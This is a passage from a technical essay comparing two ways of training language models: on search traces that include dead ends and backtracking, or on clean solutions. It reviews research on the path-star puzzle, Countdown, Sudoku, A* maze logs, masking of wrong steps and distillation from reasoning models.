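Whether the learner can behave like the expert matters most for the choice between clean solutions and searches. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested this condition on Countdown and on mathematics problems. They improved a model with reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher by fine-tuning the original model, the student, on its output. The student can represent the teacher because both are the same network with different weights. It matched the teacher, and having the teacher score the student's own attempts, much as DAgger does, added nothing.

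They then trained students on experts they could not fully imitate. For grade-school word problems they used the output of a far larger model, and for Countdown they used correct solutions with no reasoning. These students performed much worse than their experts.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that this can happen even in short tasks. Suppose an expert always gets the right answer, but only one in a thousand of its solutions uses a method the student can carry out. In the worst case, the student then needs on the order of a thousand times as many examples. So Ross and Bagnell's argument is probably weaker for language models than it first appears, at least when the student can do what the teacher does. But the writer of a clean solution often searched first and then wrote down the result, and a student may be unable to produce that text without searching too.

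### A first step that depends on the last

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a puzzle that isolates this problem. Several paths lead away from a central point and never meet, and the task is to write down the path that ends at a given goal. In this small example, the start is 7 and the goal is 21:

```
7 → 12 → 45 → 3
7 → 30 → 8  → 21
7 → 19 → 66 → 50
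```

Instead of this layout, the model gets the nine links in random order (8 → 21, 7 → 19, 45 → 3 and so on), followed by the start and the goal. It has to write 7, 30, 8, 21.

During training, a language model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens. When the model predicts 8, it can already see 30, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 30. It can find 21 from 8 in the same way. These predictions require no planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.

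The shortcut doesn't work for the 30, because three links begin with 7. To choose among them, the model has to work from the goal, 21, back through 8 to 30. The clean solution doesn't show this, since it gives the nodes in the opposite order. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the first choice is the only token it can still learn from. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) likewise traces the difficulty to this token.

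A single token is hard to learn from here because the model has to chain several lookups inside the network, and if any one of them is wrong, its guess is no better than chance. With ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, the model would face 100,000 combinations with nothing to indicate that it was getting closer.

The experiments matched this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models of two different designs on 200,000 of these graphs until the models got every training example right. On new graphs of the same shape, the models picked the right path about one time in d, where d is the number of paths, so they were guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed the path from that node to its end, even though it usually led away from the goal.

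This failure differs from the compounding error in the earlier argument because the model goes wrong at its first choice, rather than drifting away from a good plan.

A search trace such as "7, 12, 45, 3, not the goal, back to 7, 30, 8, 21, goal" would remove the difficulty. The first choice can be arbitrary, and every later step is a lookup or a comparison with the goal. Many mathematical solutions, including the one to the windmill problem described earlier, probably have the same structure as the puzzle.

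But none of the remedies researchers have tested on this puzzle uses a failed attempt. Bachmann and Nagarajan had models write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, and even small models trained from scratch learned the puzzle. They also replaced the revealed part of the answer with dummy tokens, so that the model had to work out all the nodes from the graph alone. That was usually too hard, but it worked on some easier graphs.

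*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps the training method unchanged and inserts a later node of the path into the text as a subgoal, which is enough for the model to solve the puzzle. Two other papers change the training objective. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports success from training models to predict several future tokens at once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state, which brings accuracy close to 100% on every graph tested.

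The path-star puzzle is therefore good evidence that clean solutions can hide what a learner needs, but only weak evidence that the learner needs to see dead ends. The puzzle has only one path back from the goal, so a clean solution written in reverse is enough. In Countdown, 32 could come from 4 × 8, 35 − 3, 2 + 30 or many other combinations, most of which can't be completed with the given numbers. A learner working backward would still have to search, so dead ends are harder to do without in problems like this.

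### More steps for a network of fixed depth

Even a perfectly trained model may be unable to do a whole search without writing out any steps. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before writing a token. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. In the path-star puzzle, a model that has to name the first node immediately must do all its lookups within those layers, while a model that writes the path backwards can do one lookup per token. On this argument, a written search is useful because it stores the network's intermediate results.

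Gai, Block and Risteski's *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) is the most direct test of how much search a model can take over by imitation. The teacher is a model inside a harness, a program that calls the model many times, keeps track of its answers and decides what to ask next. The student is another model, which trains on the written record of the teacher's search and then has to work without a harness or checker.

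They used two small tasks. One was to write 64 brackets of four kinds so that every bracket closes properly. The other was Sokoban, in which a player pushes a box to a target, here on a five-by-five grid with up to three walls. For each task they tested the student on puzzles like those in training and on a less familiar set, which used the four kinds of bracket in different proportions for the first task and had longer solutions for Sokoban.

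One of the harnesses does backtracking. The model proposes a step, and a checker estimates the chance that the model can still complete the puzzle. If the step lowers that chance, the harness may take it back, with probability

$$\max\left(\varepsilon,\; 1-\frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

where ε is a small minimum. A step that lowers the chance from 0.8 to 0.2 gets taken back three times out of four. The other harness runs A\* search, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of positions and always continues from the one with the lowest sum of moves so far and estimated distance to the goal. The model's part is to pick the two most promising moves at each position. The traces record every position that the search adds to its list or expands.

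Students of the same size as the model inside the teacher (about 680,000 parameters, tiny by current standards) never caught up with the teacher. On Sokoban, the A\* teacher solved 99% of the familiar puzzles and 98% of the less familiar ones. Students trained only on traces did worse than the original model, which had learned from clean solutions and used no harness. Those that started from the original model and trained on a mixture of traces and clean solutions did about as well as it. Gai and colleagues tried up to 20 times as many traces, longer training, different mixtures and traces from harder puzzles, but none of this closed the gap. Adding clean solutions reversed the harm from training on traces, but the benefit levelled off when they made up around 30% of the mixture.

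Larger students did better. With backtracking on Sokoban, the largest ones outperformed the teacher. With A\*, the gap with the teacher shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the students got larger.

A simpler procedure was also easier to copy. In this version, a checker flags a wrong bracket, and the model deletes its last four tokens and writes them again. Gai and colleagues report that a same-sized student matched this teacher on familiar brackets, but the original model was already right 94.7% of the time there, which left little room to improve. On unfamiliar brackets, the student trained on the best mixture of traces that they highlight scored 67.7%, compared with 65.0% for the original model and 87.3% for the teacher with a perfect checker.

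Their third way of closing the gap was to let the student write more. They gave a model arithmetic expressions with 20 operations and trained it to write the first L steps before answering. When L was small, it did far worse than the same model in a harness that could sample 16 candidates for each step and had a perfect checker. Accuracy jumped between L = 18 and L = 19, and with 19 or 20 steps the model did as well without the harness as with it.

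This last result supports writing out the steps, but it isn't evidence for writing out mistakes. The chain the model learned was a clean solution, with each operation in order and no mistakes. The extra serial steps come from the length of the text, so a long clean solution provides them too.

### Why some searches won't fit into a short answer

Gai and colleagues support their experiments with a proof about finding a route in a network of one-way streets. Suppose a model can answer only one question, whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. A harness can use the model to decide whether any route leads from home to the station. It uses the model to find which junctions can be reached directly from home, then which new ones can be reached from those, and so on, ticking off each junction on a list. With N junctions, this takes at most N² questions and a few lists of N ticks.

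Suppose a student must look at the whole map and answer right away. Computer scientists model a network of fixed depth as a circuit whose number of layers stays the same however large the map gets. Most of them believe that no such circuit of reasonable size can solve every route-finding problem, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no amount of training will let the student do what the harness does.

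A short chain of thought doesn't help. If the model writes 20 tokens and each can be one of two symbols, there are only about a million possible texts. A circuit can check them all in parallel with at most a couple of extra layers. The same method works whenever the text grows only as fast as the logarithm of the input's length. It fails for much longer texts, such as a complete record of the route search, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a student could learn from one.

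The Sokoban students did write out whole searches, so the theorem can't fully explain why they failed. The teacher's hidden work is a likelier cause, at least for backtracking. In one version of that harness, the decision to go back depends on a score, which is computed by having the model complete the puzzle and checking the result. The trace shows at most the rounded score, so the student has to produce that number, or the decision based on it, without first completing the puzzle and checking the result. Gai and colleagues also used 1,000 sampled completions per score when they tested the teacher, but only one when they made the traces.

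The same pattern appeared in competition mathematics with the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The harness had the model write many independent solutions and then merge them in stages. This reached 43.6% with 85 calls per problem, compared with about 31% for a single attempt. Students trained to write the attempts and the merged solution in one go levelled off near 36%. A student with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher, but a larger model would probably do better at mathematics even without these traces.

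The searches most worth copying may also be too long to fit into a training example. Gai and colleagues found that, with a model built for writing proofs, merging gave no clear benefit until the harness made 40 calls. By then a full record was about 1.4 million tokens long, while the model's context window held only 262,000.

### Learning the errors along with the search

All of these arguments leave out the drawback mentioned earlier, that a model trained on searches also learns to make the wrong moves.

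Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, worked out how bad this can get. They consider an expert who acts at random, or from some other bad source, in a fraction η of steps, and a learner that wants to do as well as the expert would without those errors. In the worst case, the number of recordings the learner needs grows in proportion to

$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$$

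where H is the number of steps. For 50 steps, that is a factor of about 1.7 if the expert errs in 1% of steps, and about 240 if the expert errs in 10%. The exponential growth disappears if the learner can ask the same unreliable expert about the situations that it reaches itself. Search traces should usually be a milder case, since a wrong step that the solver takes back costs little except length.

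There is also evidence that models can learn from corrected mistakes without making many of their own. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes training models from scratch on school mathematics problems with wrong steps added, each followed immediately by its correction. The models became more accurate, and they rarely made mistakes even when the training data had many. This may be partly because, if one step in five is wrong, the right step is still the most probable one at every point, so a model that writes the most probable text will choose it. In a real search, wrong moves can easily outnumber right ones, so this may not hold. A solver may also follow a dead end for many lines before noticing, whereas the mistakes in those data were added deliberately and corrected at once.

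A developer can also keep the mistakes in the text but stop the model from learning to write them. This is called masking, and it changes the loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for tokens in a wrong step and 1 for the rest. In the Countdown trace from the beginning, the tokens of "25 + 3 = 28" would get a 0, and those of "Go back to 25, 30, 3, 4" a 1. The model still reads the failed attempt and learns what to write after it. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) applies the loss only to the new continuation that follows a faulty beginning. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes masking a wrong first answer while training on the critique and revision that come after it, and *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) does much the same for the wrong thoughts and actions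 of software agents.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) describes a model that learned to fix software from records of another agent's work. The developers used a simple text search to find error messages in these records, then masked the actions that had caused them. They kept actions whose errors came from reproducing a bug or running a test, because such errors are a normal part of the job. Masking raised performance by a little over 2 percentage points.

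Masking is only a partial remedy, because someone has to decide which steps are wrong. A failed command produces an error message, but a move like 25 + 3 = 28 turns out to be a dead end only later. If we mask every such move, the model learns how to recover from failed attempts but not which attempts are worth making. Its own failures may then differ from the ones it learned to recover from. Masking probably works best for mistakes that no good solver would repeat, such as a mistyped command.

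### Starting again instead of turning back

A model trained only on clean solutions can also recover from mistakes by starting over, as in the best-of-n sampling described earlier. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts solve the problem about 88% of the time. If a search trace is 20 times as long as a clean solution, those 20 attempts take as much text as one search trace, so a model trained on search traces has to solve more than 88% of such problems to do better.

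The path-star puzzle shows that a model can do well by guessing and checking, even if it never learned to plan. With ten paths, a model trained on clean solutions guesses the right one about a tenth of the time. If it samples its first node at random on each attempt, it will find the goal within 20 attempts 88% of the time. Checking an attempt is trivial because it only requires seeing whether the path ends at the goal.

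The calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that the model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in one half of the set and no chance of solving the rest, perhaps because it always starts those with the same bad idea. The average success rate is still 10%, but 20 attempts now solve only about 49% of the problems, and further attempts add almost nothing.

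Starting over also becomes inefficient when a problem needs several lucky choices in a row. With three choices among ten options each, a blind attempt succeeds once in a thousand, and 20 attempts give a 2% chance. If each wrong choice shows up immediately, a solver who goes back one step at a time keeps the earlier right choices and needs at most 30 tries. That advantage disappears if mistakes show up only at the end. Gai and colleagues cite a related proof by Parsa Mirtaheri and others that one long chain of thought can solve a connectivity problem that a very large number of short ones can't, again assuming a standard conjecture. But in that proof the short chains' answers are combined by majority vote, which is weaker than having a checker pick out a correct one.

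Repeated sampling also requires that the learner can start over without having to undo its last attempt. A model can throw away a page of text, but a robot that has dropped a shirt on the floor has to pick it up before trying again. For written puzzles, whether repeated sampling or backtracking works better depends on how early dead ends become apparent and how much text it takes to explore them. Qin and colleagues found that repeated sampling worked better in Countdown, while backtracking worked better in Sudoku.

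## What happened when models were trained on the search logs of algorithms?

Much of the evidence on process imitation comes from search algorithms, whose logs are the easiest records to collect. In the early experiments, models trained on these logs usually beat models trained on clean solutions. Those experiments did not account for logs being far longer than solutions, but Qin and colleagues later did.

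### Mazes and box-pushing puzzles

*Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to navigate mazes. The expert was a breadth-first search that spread out from the starting square until it reached the goal, then traced the route back. Each time the search spread, the program saved a grid showing which squares it had reached and by which move. The network learned to predict each grid from the one before it, and to predict its move from the last grid. The grids include every dead end the search ran into, as arrays of numbers rather than text.

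A comparison network learned only which move to make from each square. It was almost perfect in the mazes it had trained on but never reached the goal in new mazes of 32 by 32 squares. The network that copied the search succeeded in 100% of new mazes after training on at most 40. Using the search to choose the move mattered. When Yang and colleagues had a network predict the search grids only as a side task, this helped in smaller mazes but not in the 32-by-32 ones.

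They also tried simple video games, where the expert was Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays out many possible futures before each move. A full log would have been too complicated, so they kept only the best line of play. The network had to predict where that line ended and then its moves in reverse order. This again beat copying the moves alone, but the record contained no dead ends. It was a solution written backwards, like the one that solved the path-star puzzle.

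Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, put the log into text. They used A\*, the algorithm in one of Gai and colleagues' harnesses. Suppose a maze has three rows and three columns, with walls at (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the task is to get from (0, 0) to (1, 2). In slightly simplified notation, the training text could look like this:

```
create 0 0   c0 h3
close  0 0   c0 h3
create 1 0   c1 h2
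create 0 1   c1 h2
close  1 0   c1 h2
close  0 1   c1 h2
create 0 2   c2 h1
close  0 2   c2 h1
create 1 2   c3 h0
close  1 2   c3 h0
plan   0 0,  0 1,  0 2,  1 2
```

A "create" line puts a square on the list, and a "close" line marks it as explored. The number after c counts the moves so far, and the number after h estimates how many remain. A\* next explores the listed square with the lowest sum of the two. The square (1, 0) is a dead end, so closing it adds no new squares. A clean-solution model trains only on the last line.

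With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the clean-solution models did much worse than the search models, and even the smallest search model (15 million parameters) beat much larger clean-solution models. For more than 90% of the test mazes, the search models reproduced a log thousands of tokens long without one wrong token, so small errors don't have to accumulate over a long text. But the search traces were ten to a hundred times as long as the clean solutions. Each model had 64 attempts per maze in most of these tests, so the search models generated far more text.

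The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. With 45 million parameters, the search model found the shortest solution to 90.8% of 200 new puzzles, and the clean-solution model did so for 86.8%. These models had over 60 times as many parameters as the students whose performance A\* traces had harmed in Gai and colleagues' experiments. With 175 million parameters, the rates were 93.2% and 90.0%, and the clean-solution model did as well as the search model when solutions of any length counted.

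Lehnert and colleagues then shortened the searches. In the small maze above, A\* ranks (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally. The researchers used a version that breaks such ties at random, so the model learned to write different searches for the same puzzle. For each training puzzle, they had the model write 32 searches and kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, if it was shorter than the original log. They fine-tuned the model on the result and repeated the process twice. The final 45-million-parameter model, called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of the puzzles optimally, and its searches were 26.8% shorter than those of A\*.

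In the small maze, A\* produces its shortest log when, by chance, it explores (0, 1) and then (0, 2) and never closes (1, 0). A model trained on thousands of such short logs can probably learn which squares tend to be worth exploring, and then it no longer needs to write out the bad ones. Part of the search therefore moves from the text into the network, and the text gets closer to a clean solution.

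### Learning from poor searches

A\* searches are good training data for mazes, but for most problems nobody has such an algorithm. In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from searches that often fail. They used the puzzle Countdown, with four numbers and targets from 10 to 100. They avoided five numbers because a single trace could then run to 60,000 tokens, and their model could handle only 4,096.

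They wrote twelve search strategies, each of which uses one of two rules of thumb to judge how promising a state is. One rule measures how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target, and the other measures how far that sum is from the nearest factor of the target. In the puzzle of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, the move 30 − 25 = 5 leaves 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 12. That is 20 away from 32, but only 4 away from 8 or 16, which are factors of 32. The move 25 + 3 = 28 leaves 30, 4 and 28, which add up to 62, or 30 away by either rule. So both rules favour the move that leads to the solution.

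Ten of the strategies are breadth-first searches, which keep only the best one to five states at each step. The other two are depth-first searches, which drop any state whose distance is greater than the target. These limits keep the traces short, but they also miss solutions. For example, if the last step towards a target of 12 is 60 ÷ 5, a depth-first search with the sum rule drops the state one step before the answer, because 60 and 5 add up to 65, which is 53 away from 12.

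As a result, only 57% of the 500,000 training traces reach the target. Each trace lists the remaining numbers, the operations tried, the comparison with the target and the state the search returns to. It doesn't include the scores from the rules of thumb, so a model has to infer why the search chooses one state over another.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on these traces, which included only about 285,000 correct solutions. They trained a second model of the same size, for the same number of updates, on clean solutions to all 500,000 puzzles. With one attempt at each new puzzle, the search model solved 51.27% and the clean-solution model 25.73%. The gap was similar for targets that were not in either model's training data.

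The model trained on search logs did slightly worse than the average of the strategies it had learned from, and it made about two arithmetic errors per trace. Unlike a search program, which has exact arithmetic built in, the model had to do the sums itself. It didn't follow any one strategy closely. The closest match was depth-first search with the sum rule, with an overlap of 0.57 in the states visited, on a scale from 0 to 1.

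The researchers then tried to improve the search model in two ways. First, they had it write 100,000 successful traces, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process until it stopped helping, after three rounds. This added about 5 percentage points. The second method, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short traces, added about 6.

The improved models also solved about 36% of 10,000 training puzzles on which the original trace had failed. However, each trace came from a single strategy, and another of the twelve might have succeeded. The models also solved about 4% of 10,000 puzzles that none of the strategies could solve, which is better evidence that they went slightly beyond what they had copied.

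### The same comparison with equal computation

Qin and colleagues changed two things. They trained the clean-solution model only on the 285,000 puzzles that their search algorithm had solved, so that it saw no more solutions than the search model. More importantly, they gave both models the same amount of computation at test time. The search model could write one long trace of up to 4,096 tokens, while the clean-solution model used its share for best-of-n sampling.

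Long texts are expensive because a language model looks back at all the earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. For n texts of T tokens each, the number of look-backs is

$$n\cdot\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

Writing one text of 4,096 tokens requires about 8.4 million attention comparisons between tokens. Eight texts of 512 tokens each, the clean-solution model's limit per text, have the same total length but require only about 1.05 million. Short attempts therefore take less computation per token, though the total saving is less than eightfold because the rest of the computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

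On Countdown, with models of 17 million parameters, the model trained on clean solutions did better than the one trained on search logs at every computation budget. Its accuracy kept rising by a similar amount each time the budget doubled, while the search model gained less and less from longer traces. With full-length traces, the search model solved 102 of 200 new puzzles.

The search model did better on Sudoku. The researchers used hard puzzles with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. Their search algorithm applied seven techniques that human players use, guessed when none of them worked, and backtracked when a guess led to a contradiction. The algorithm solved 98% of about three million puzzles, and both models trained on 2.8 million of them. Each model had 38 million parameters.

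### What went wrong on Countdown

One cause was that the search model copied the algorithm's inefficiency. Qin and colleagues counted how many wrong end results each solver reached before it found the answer. On puzzles where the algorithm reached many, the search model tended to reach many too. The clean-solution model solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts, far fewer than the algorithm needed, although its training texts contained nothing about how to search. Learning only what solutions look like guided its attempts better than copying the algorithm's search would have.

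The algorithm's success rate also seems to have limited how well the search model could do. Its traces solved 57% of the training puzzles, as did those in *Stream of Search*. As the researchers increased model size from 3 million to 144 million parameters, the search model got no better at Countdown, while the clean-solution model kept improving. On Sudoku, where the algorithm solved nearly every puzzle, larger search models did better. The Countdown result is therefore partly due to the mediocre search algorithm used there.

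Qin and colleagues couldn't find a better search algorithm to train on. Keeping more states in a breadth-first search let it find more solutions but made its traces longer. Training on a mixture of 32 strategies helped. The resulting model came close to the success rate of its training traces, but it still didn't outperform the model trained on clean solutions.

The other cause was excess wording. In the search trace at the beginning, the solver has 30 and 32 left and writes out 62, 2 and 960 before going back. A network can probably compute in one step that 30 and 32 don't make 32, so writing this down wastes tokens. Qin and colleagues removed the last step of the search from the traces and trained a new model. It solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, about as many as the clean-solution model solved with repeated attempts, though it failed on 19 that the original search model had solved. The new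 traces still contain dead ends and backtracking, and omit only the part of the search that the network can do internally.

Neither cause explains why Sudoku gave the opposite result. Qin and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how many choices each puzzle requires in a row. Four-number Countdown takes three steps, whereas a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. A solver that gets each step right 95% of the time would get 50 right in a row in less than 8% of attempts.

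They tested this explanation by making Countdown deeper and Sudoku shallower. In the deeper Countdown, players get eight numbers and must use the first four to make the fifth, then use the last four to make the target. The clean-solution model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the search model overtook it. In the shallower Sudoku, with about 30 cells filled in at the start, the search model's lead shrank for the larger models, but the smaller ones showed no clear trend. The results from both games support the explanation, but each game had only 200 test puzzles.

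### What reward training did to each model

Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further on the same puzzles, using reinforcement learning on checked answers. The search model's score rose from 51% to nearly 70% at full length, well above the 57% of the algorithm it had learned from. The number of wrong results it reached on each puzzle also no longer matched the algorithm's, which suggests it had found other ways to search.

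The clean-solution model improved differently. It now solved 82 of the 200 puzzles on its first attempt, but the untrained version could already solve all 82 within 64 attempts. Reward had made those solutions more probable and the model's attempts more alike, so extra attempts no longer helped much. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that most of the improvement from this kind of training comes from models learning to solve on the first attempt what they could already solve in many. It also describes a partial remedy, which is to give the model a hint when every attempt at a problem fails but still have it work out the reasoning itself.

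The two models probably differ because a search trace contains many guesses in one attempt, while a clean solution contains only one. A search trace is rewarded if any of its guesses works, so reward training encourages the model trained on traces to vary its guesses, whereas the model trained on clean solutions does best by always making its most likely guess. If this explanation is right, a developer who plans to add reward training has a reason to prefer search traces even where clean solutions give better results at first.

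### Do the two papers disagree?

The search models in the two papers scored 51.27% and 51%, although one had about 15 times as many parameters. Single-attempt results are similar for a pretrained model, Llama 3.2-1B. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (Moon, Park and Song) reports 55.3% when it is trained on search traces, and *Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 28.6% when it is trained on clean solutions. So the twofold gap in *Stream of Search* looks real.

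The papers disagree on how many attempts the clean-solution model should get. Gandhi and colleagues gave it one. If each attempt had an independent 25.73% chance of success, three attempts would solve about 59% of the puzzles, more than the search model solved, and three clean solutions are much shorter than a long search.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. Moon and colleagues' search-trained model solved 55.3% of the puzzles with one attempt. Two independent attempts at that rate would solve 80%, but the model solved 63.8% with two attempts and only 77.1% with 32. If the attempts of the clean-solution model in *Stream of Search* were as closely related, it would have needed more than three to catch up. The clean-solution model of Qin and colleagues did catch up within the same computation budget, so its attempts must have been varied enough.

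It also had a perfect checker. Qin and colleagues tried doing without one by taking the answer that came up most often, and the clean-solution model then did hardly better than with a single attempt. (Countdown puzzles often have several correct solutions, which split the vote, so this test is a little harsh.)

Using a poor checker to choose among several answers can give worse results than sampling just one. Yang, Zhu and colleagues sampled several answers per puzzle and used a trained reward model to pick the best. The Llama 3.2-1B model solved 41% of the puzzles with 8 samples but only 26% with 32, less than the 28.6% it solved with a single answer. More samples mean more chances to produce a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly. A 3-billion-parameter model's score fell less, from 48% to 44%.

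On Countdown, search traces are much better training data for a model that gets only one attempt. With a fast and exact checker, it is better to spend the same computation on many attempts by a model trained on clean solutions, though this doesn't hold on Sudoku. The search model would also do worse without a way to check answers, because it stops when a result matches the target. In Countdown, that check only requires comparing two numbers. In problems where right answers are hard to recognize, a search model may stop at the wrong place or never stop.

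### Using clean solutions to steer a search

A developer who has clean solutions can use them to make better searches, and so doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of text. Moon and colleagues first gave a search-trained model part of the solution as a hint. This made its searches much more successful, but the model often assigned the resulting traces low probability, which makes them awkward to learn from. Their final method, Guided-ReST, mixes the solution into the search one step at a time.

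In the puzzle with 25, 30, 3 and 4, the model might start by trying 25 + 3, then 30 + 4, then 25 × 4. A program picks one of these first moves at random, replaces it with the correct one, 30 − 25 = 5, and deletes everything after it. The model continues from 3, 4 and 5, perhaps trying 3 × 4 and 5 − 3. The program replaces one of these moves with 5 + 3 = 8, and the model continues until it finds 8 × 4 = 32. The finished trace still contains some of the model's own wrong moves, but it always includes every step of a correct solution. The researchers fine-tune the model on such traces and repeat the procedure several times.

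They compared this with ReST, in which a model trains on its own successful traces without any steering. The figures are the percentages of Countdown puzzles that Llama 3.2-1B solved with a given number of attempts:

| Training | 1 attempt | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search traces from algorithms | 55.3 | 63.8 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| The same, then ReST | 62.3 | 67.7 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
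| The same, then Guided-ReST | 62.7 | 75.3 | 90.8 | 96.8 |

With one attempt, the two fine-tuned models performed equally well. With 32 attempts, the model trained on its own successes (ReST) did no better than the model without extra training, while the steered model solved almost every puzzle. This is probably because a model can collect successful traces only for puzzles it can already solve, whereas steering produces successful traces for the others too. Subsequent reinforcement learning improved the steered model but not the ReST model.

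The benefit was much smaller when Moon and colleagues applied the method to program repair, where each search step is a complete program, than it was in Countdown. On one set of programming-contest problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 33.9% within 32 attempts after training with Guided-ReST and 30.4% after training with ReST. On another set the figures were 37.6% and 35.9%, and with a single attempt there was no difference.

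### Teaching only the decision to go back

Yang, Zhu and colleagues' self-backtracking method uses much less of the search. Half of the training texts are clean solutions, and the other half start with correct steps, add one wrong step and end with a marker that means "go back". The researchers mask the wrong step, so the model learns only to recognise it. Only a fifth of the wrong steps are real dead ends from a depth-first search. The others are deliberate mistakes, either bad arithmetic or the use of a number that isn't available.

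At test time, a program outside the model runs the search. It samples up to 32 continuations and sets aside those that contain the marker. It can back up one step in some of these and have the model try again. It then chooses the remaining solution to which the model assigns the highest probability. With Llama 3.2-1B, this method solved 73.5% of the puzzles, compared with 28.6% for a single answer from the model trained only on clean solutions.

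Most of that gain has little to do with returning to earlier steps. The program still reached 70.7% when it only discarded the marked continuations and never went back. Without the program, the self-backtracking model solved 28.9% with a single answer, about the same as the model trained on clean solutions. Training on wrong steps had given the model a usable checker, which the program used to choose among many attempts. Yang, Zhu and colleagues' main comparison omits the obvious baseline, a clean-solution model with 32 attempts and an exact arithmetic check, the arrangement that did so well for Qin and colleagues.

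The 3-billion-parameter version scored 64.1%, lower than the smaller one, even though it made fewer arithmetic errors. The researchers suggest that it needed more training data, but they didn't test this. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later published a version of the paper that adds a maze task, in which self-backtracking improved both success and efficiency.

In a last experiment, they fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions this search had found, leaving out the failed branches. After one round, the model's single answers had improved by about 40 percentage points and were nearly as good as the full search, and after three rounds they were better than it. On a puzzle as small as four-number Countdown, a model may need search mainly to find good solutions to train on, and may need little of it afterwards.

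## Should dead ends be cut from the reasoning that one language model learns from another?

For problems that a search algorithm can't solve, developers usually get records of search from another language model. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write thousands of tokens before they answer, including ideas they abandon. Distillation normally trains the student model on all of this text, but a developer can edit it first.

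Suppose a teacher model writes this about making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4:

> Try 25 + 3 = 28, then 28 + 4 = 32. But the 30 is unused. Perhaps start with a multiplication? Alternatively, 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, 8 × 4 = 32. Let me check: 30, 25, 3 and 4 each appear once. Is there another way? 30 + 3 = 33, 33 − 25 = 8, 8 × 4 = 32. Yes, same result.

An editor could delete the attempt that left the 30 unused, the idea about multiplication that the teacher never followed up, or everything after the first correct solution. Cruder options are to cut the text off at a fixed length or to throw out the whole trace and train on others. Researchers call nearly all of these "pruning" or "filtering", and their results seem to contradict each other because the studies removed different things.

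### Two teachers, the same problems

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, had two teacher models solve the same set of about 500,000 difficult mathematics problems. The teachers were DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The researchers kept only traces that reached the correct answer in under 32,000 tokens, then fine-tuned four student models on each teacher's traces separately and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy, and the number in each student's name is its size in billions of parameters.

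| Student | Trained on R1's traces | Trained on gpt-oss's traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The Qwen students did about equally well with either teacher on the easiest test, so the gap in their scores comes from the harder tests. Longer training didn't close the gap for the two students the researchers checked. Raising the limit on students' output from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens didn't close it either.

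The students' loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 per token on R1's traces and around 0.6 on gpt-oss's, so R1's were easier to learn by the usual measure. R1 was nevertheless the worse teacher, and a developer who chose by average loss would have picked it. Li and colleagues attribute R1's lower average to its larger share of routine text, such as simple arithmetic, which a student soon predicts almost perfectly. On words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" or "Thus", the losses after training were much closer in proportion, at about 1.5 for R1 and 1.8 for gpt-oss.

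The researchers had another model label each step in 100 traces per teacher. R1 took about 260 steps per problem and gpt-oss about 113. A third of R1's steps proposed a new idea, compared with 22.5% of gpt-oss's. R1 followed one proposal immediately with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Explicit checking and backtracking together made up less than 5% of each teacher's steps.

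The dead ends in R1's reasoning are often quite different from those in a search algorithm's log. A search program follows a branch until the branch fails or a rule cuts it off, but R1's reasoning often introduces an idea and moves on without working anything out. The text used to train the student then shows that R1 dropped the idea, but not why.

Students trained on R1's traces learned this habit. One, a Qwen3-8B model, was asked to find where a parabola meets a copy of itself rotated by 60 degrees. It listed four ideas in a row, including that the point might stay in place under the rotation, which is true only of the origin. After a few lines of geometry, it went back to guessing.

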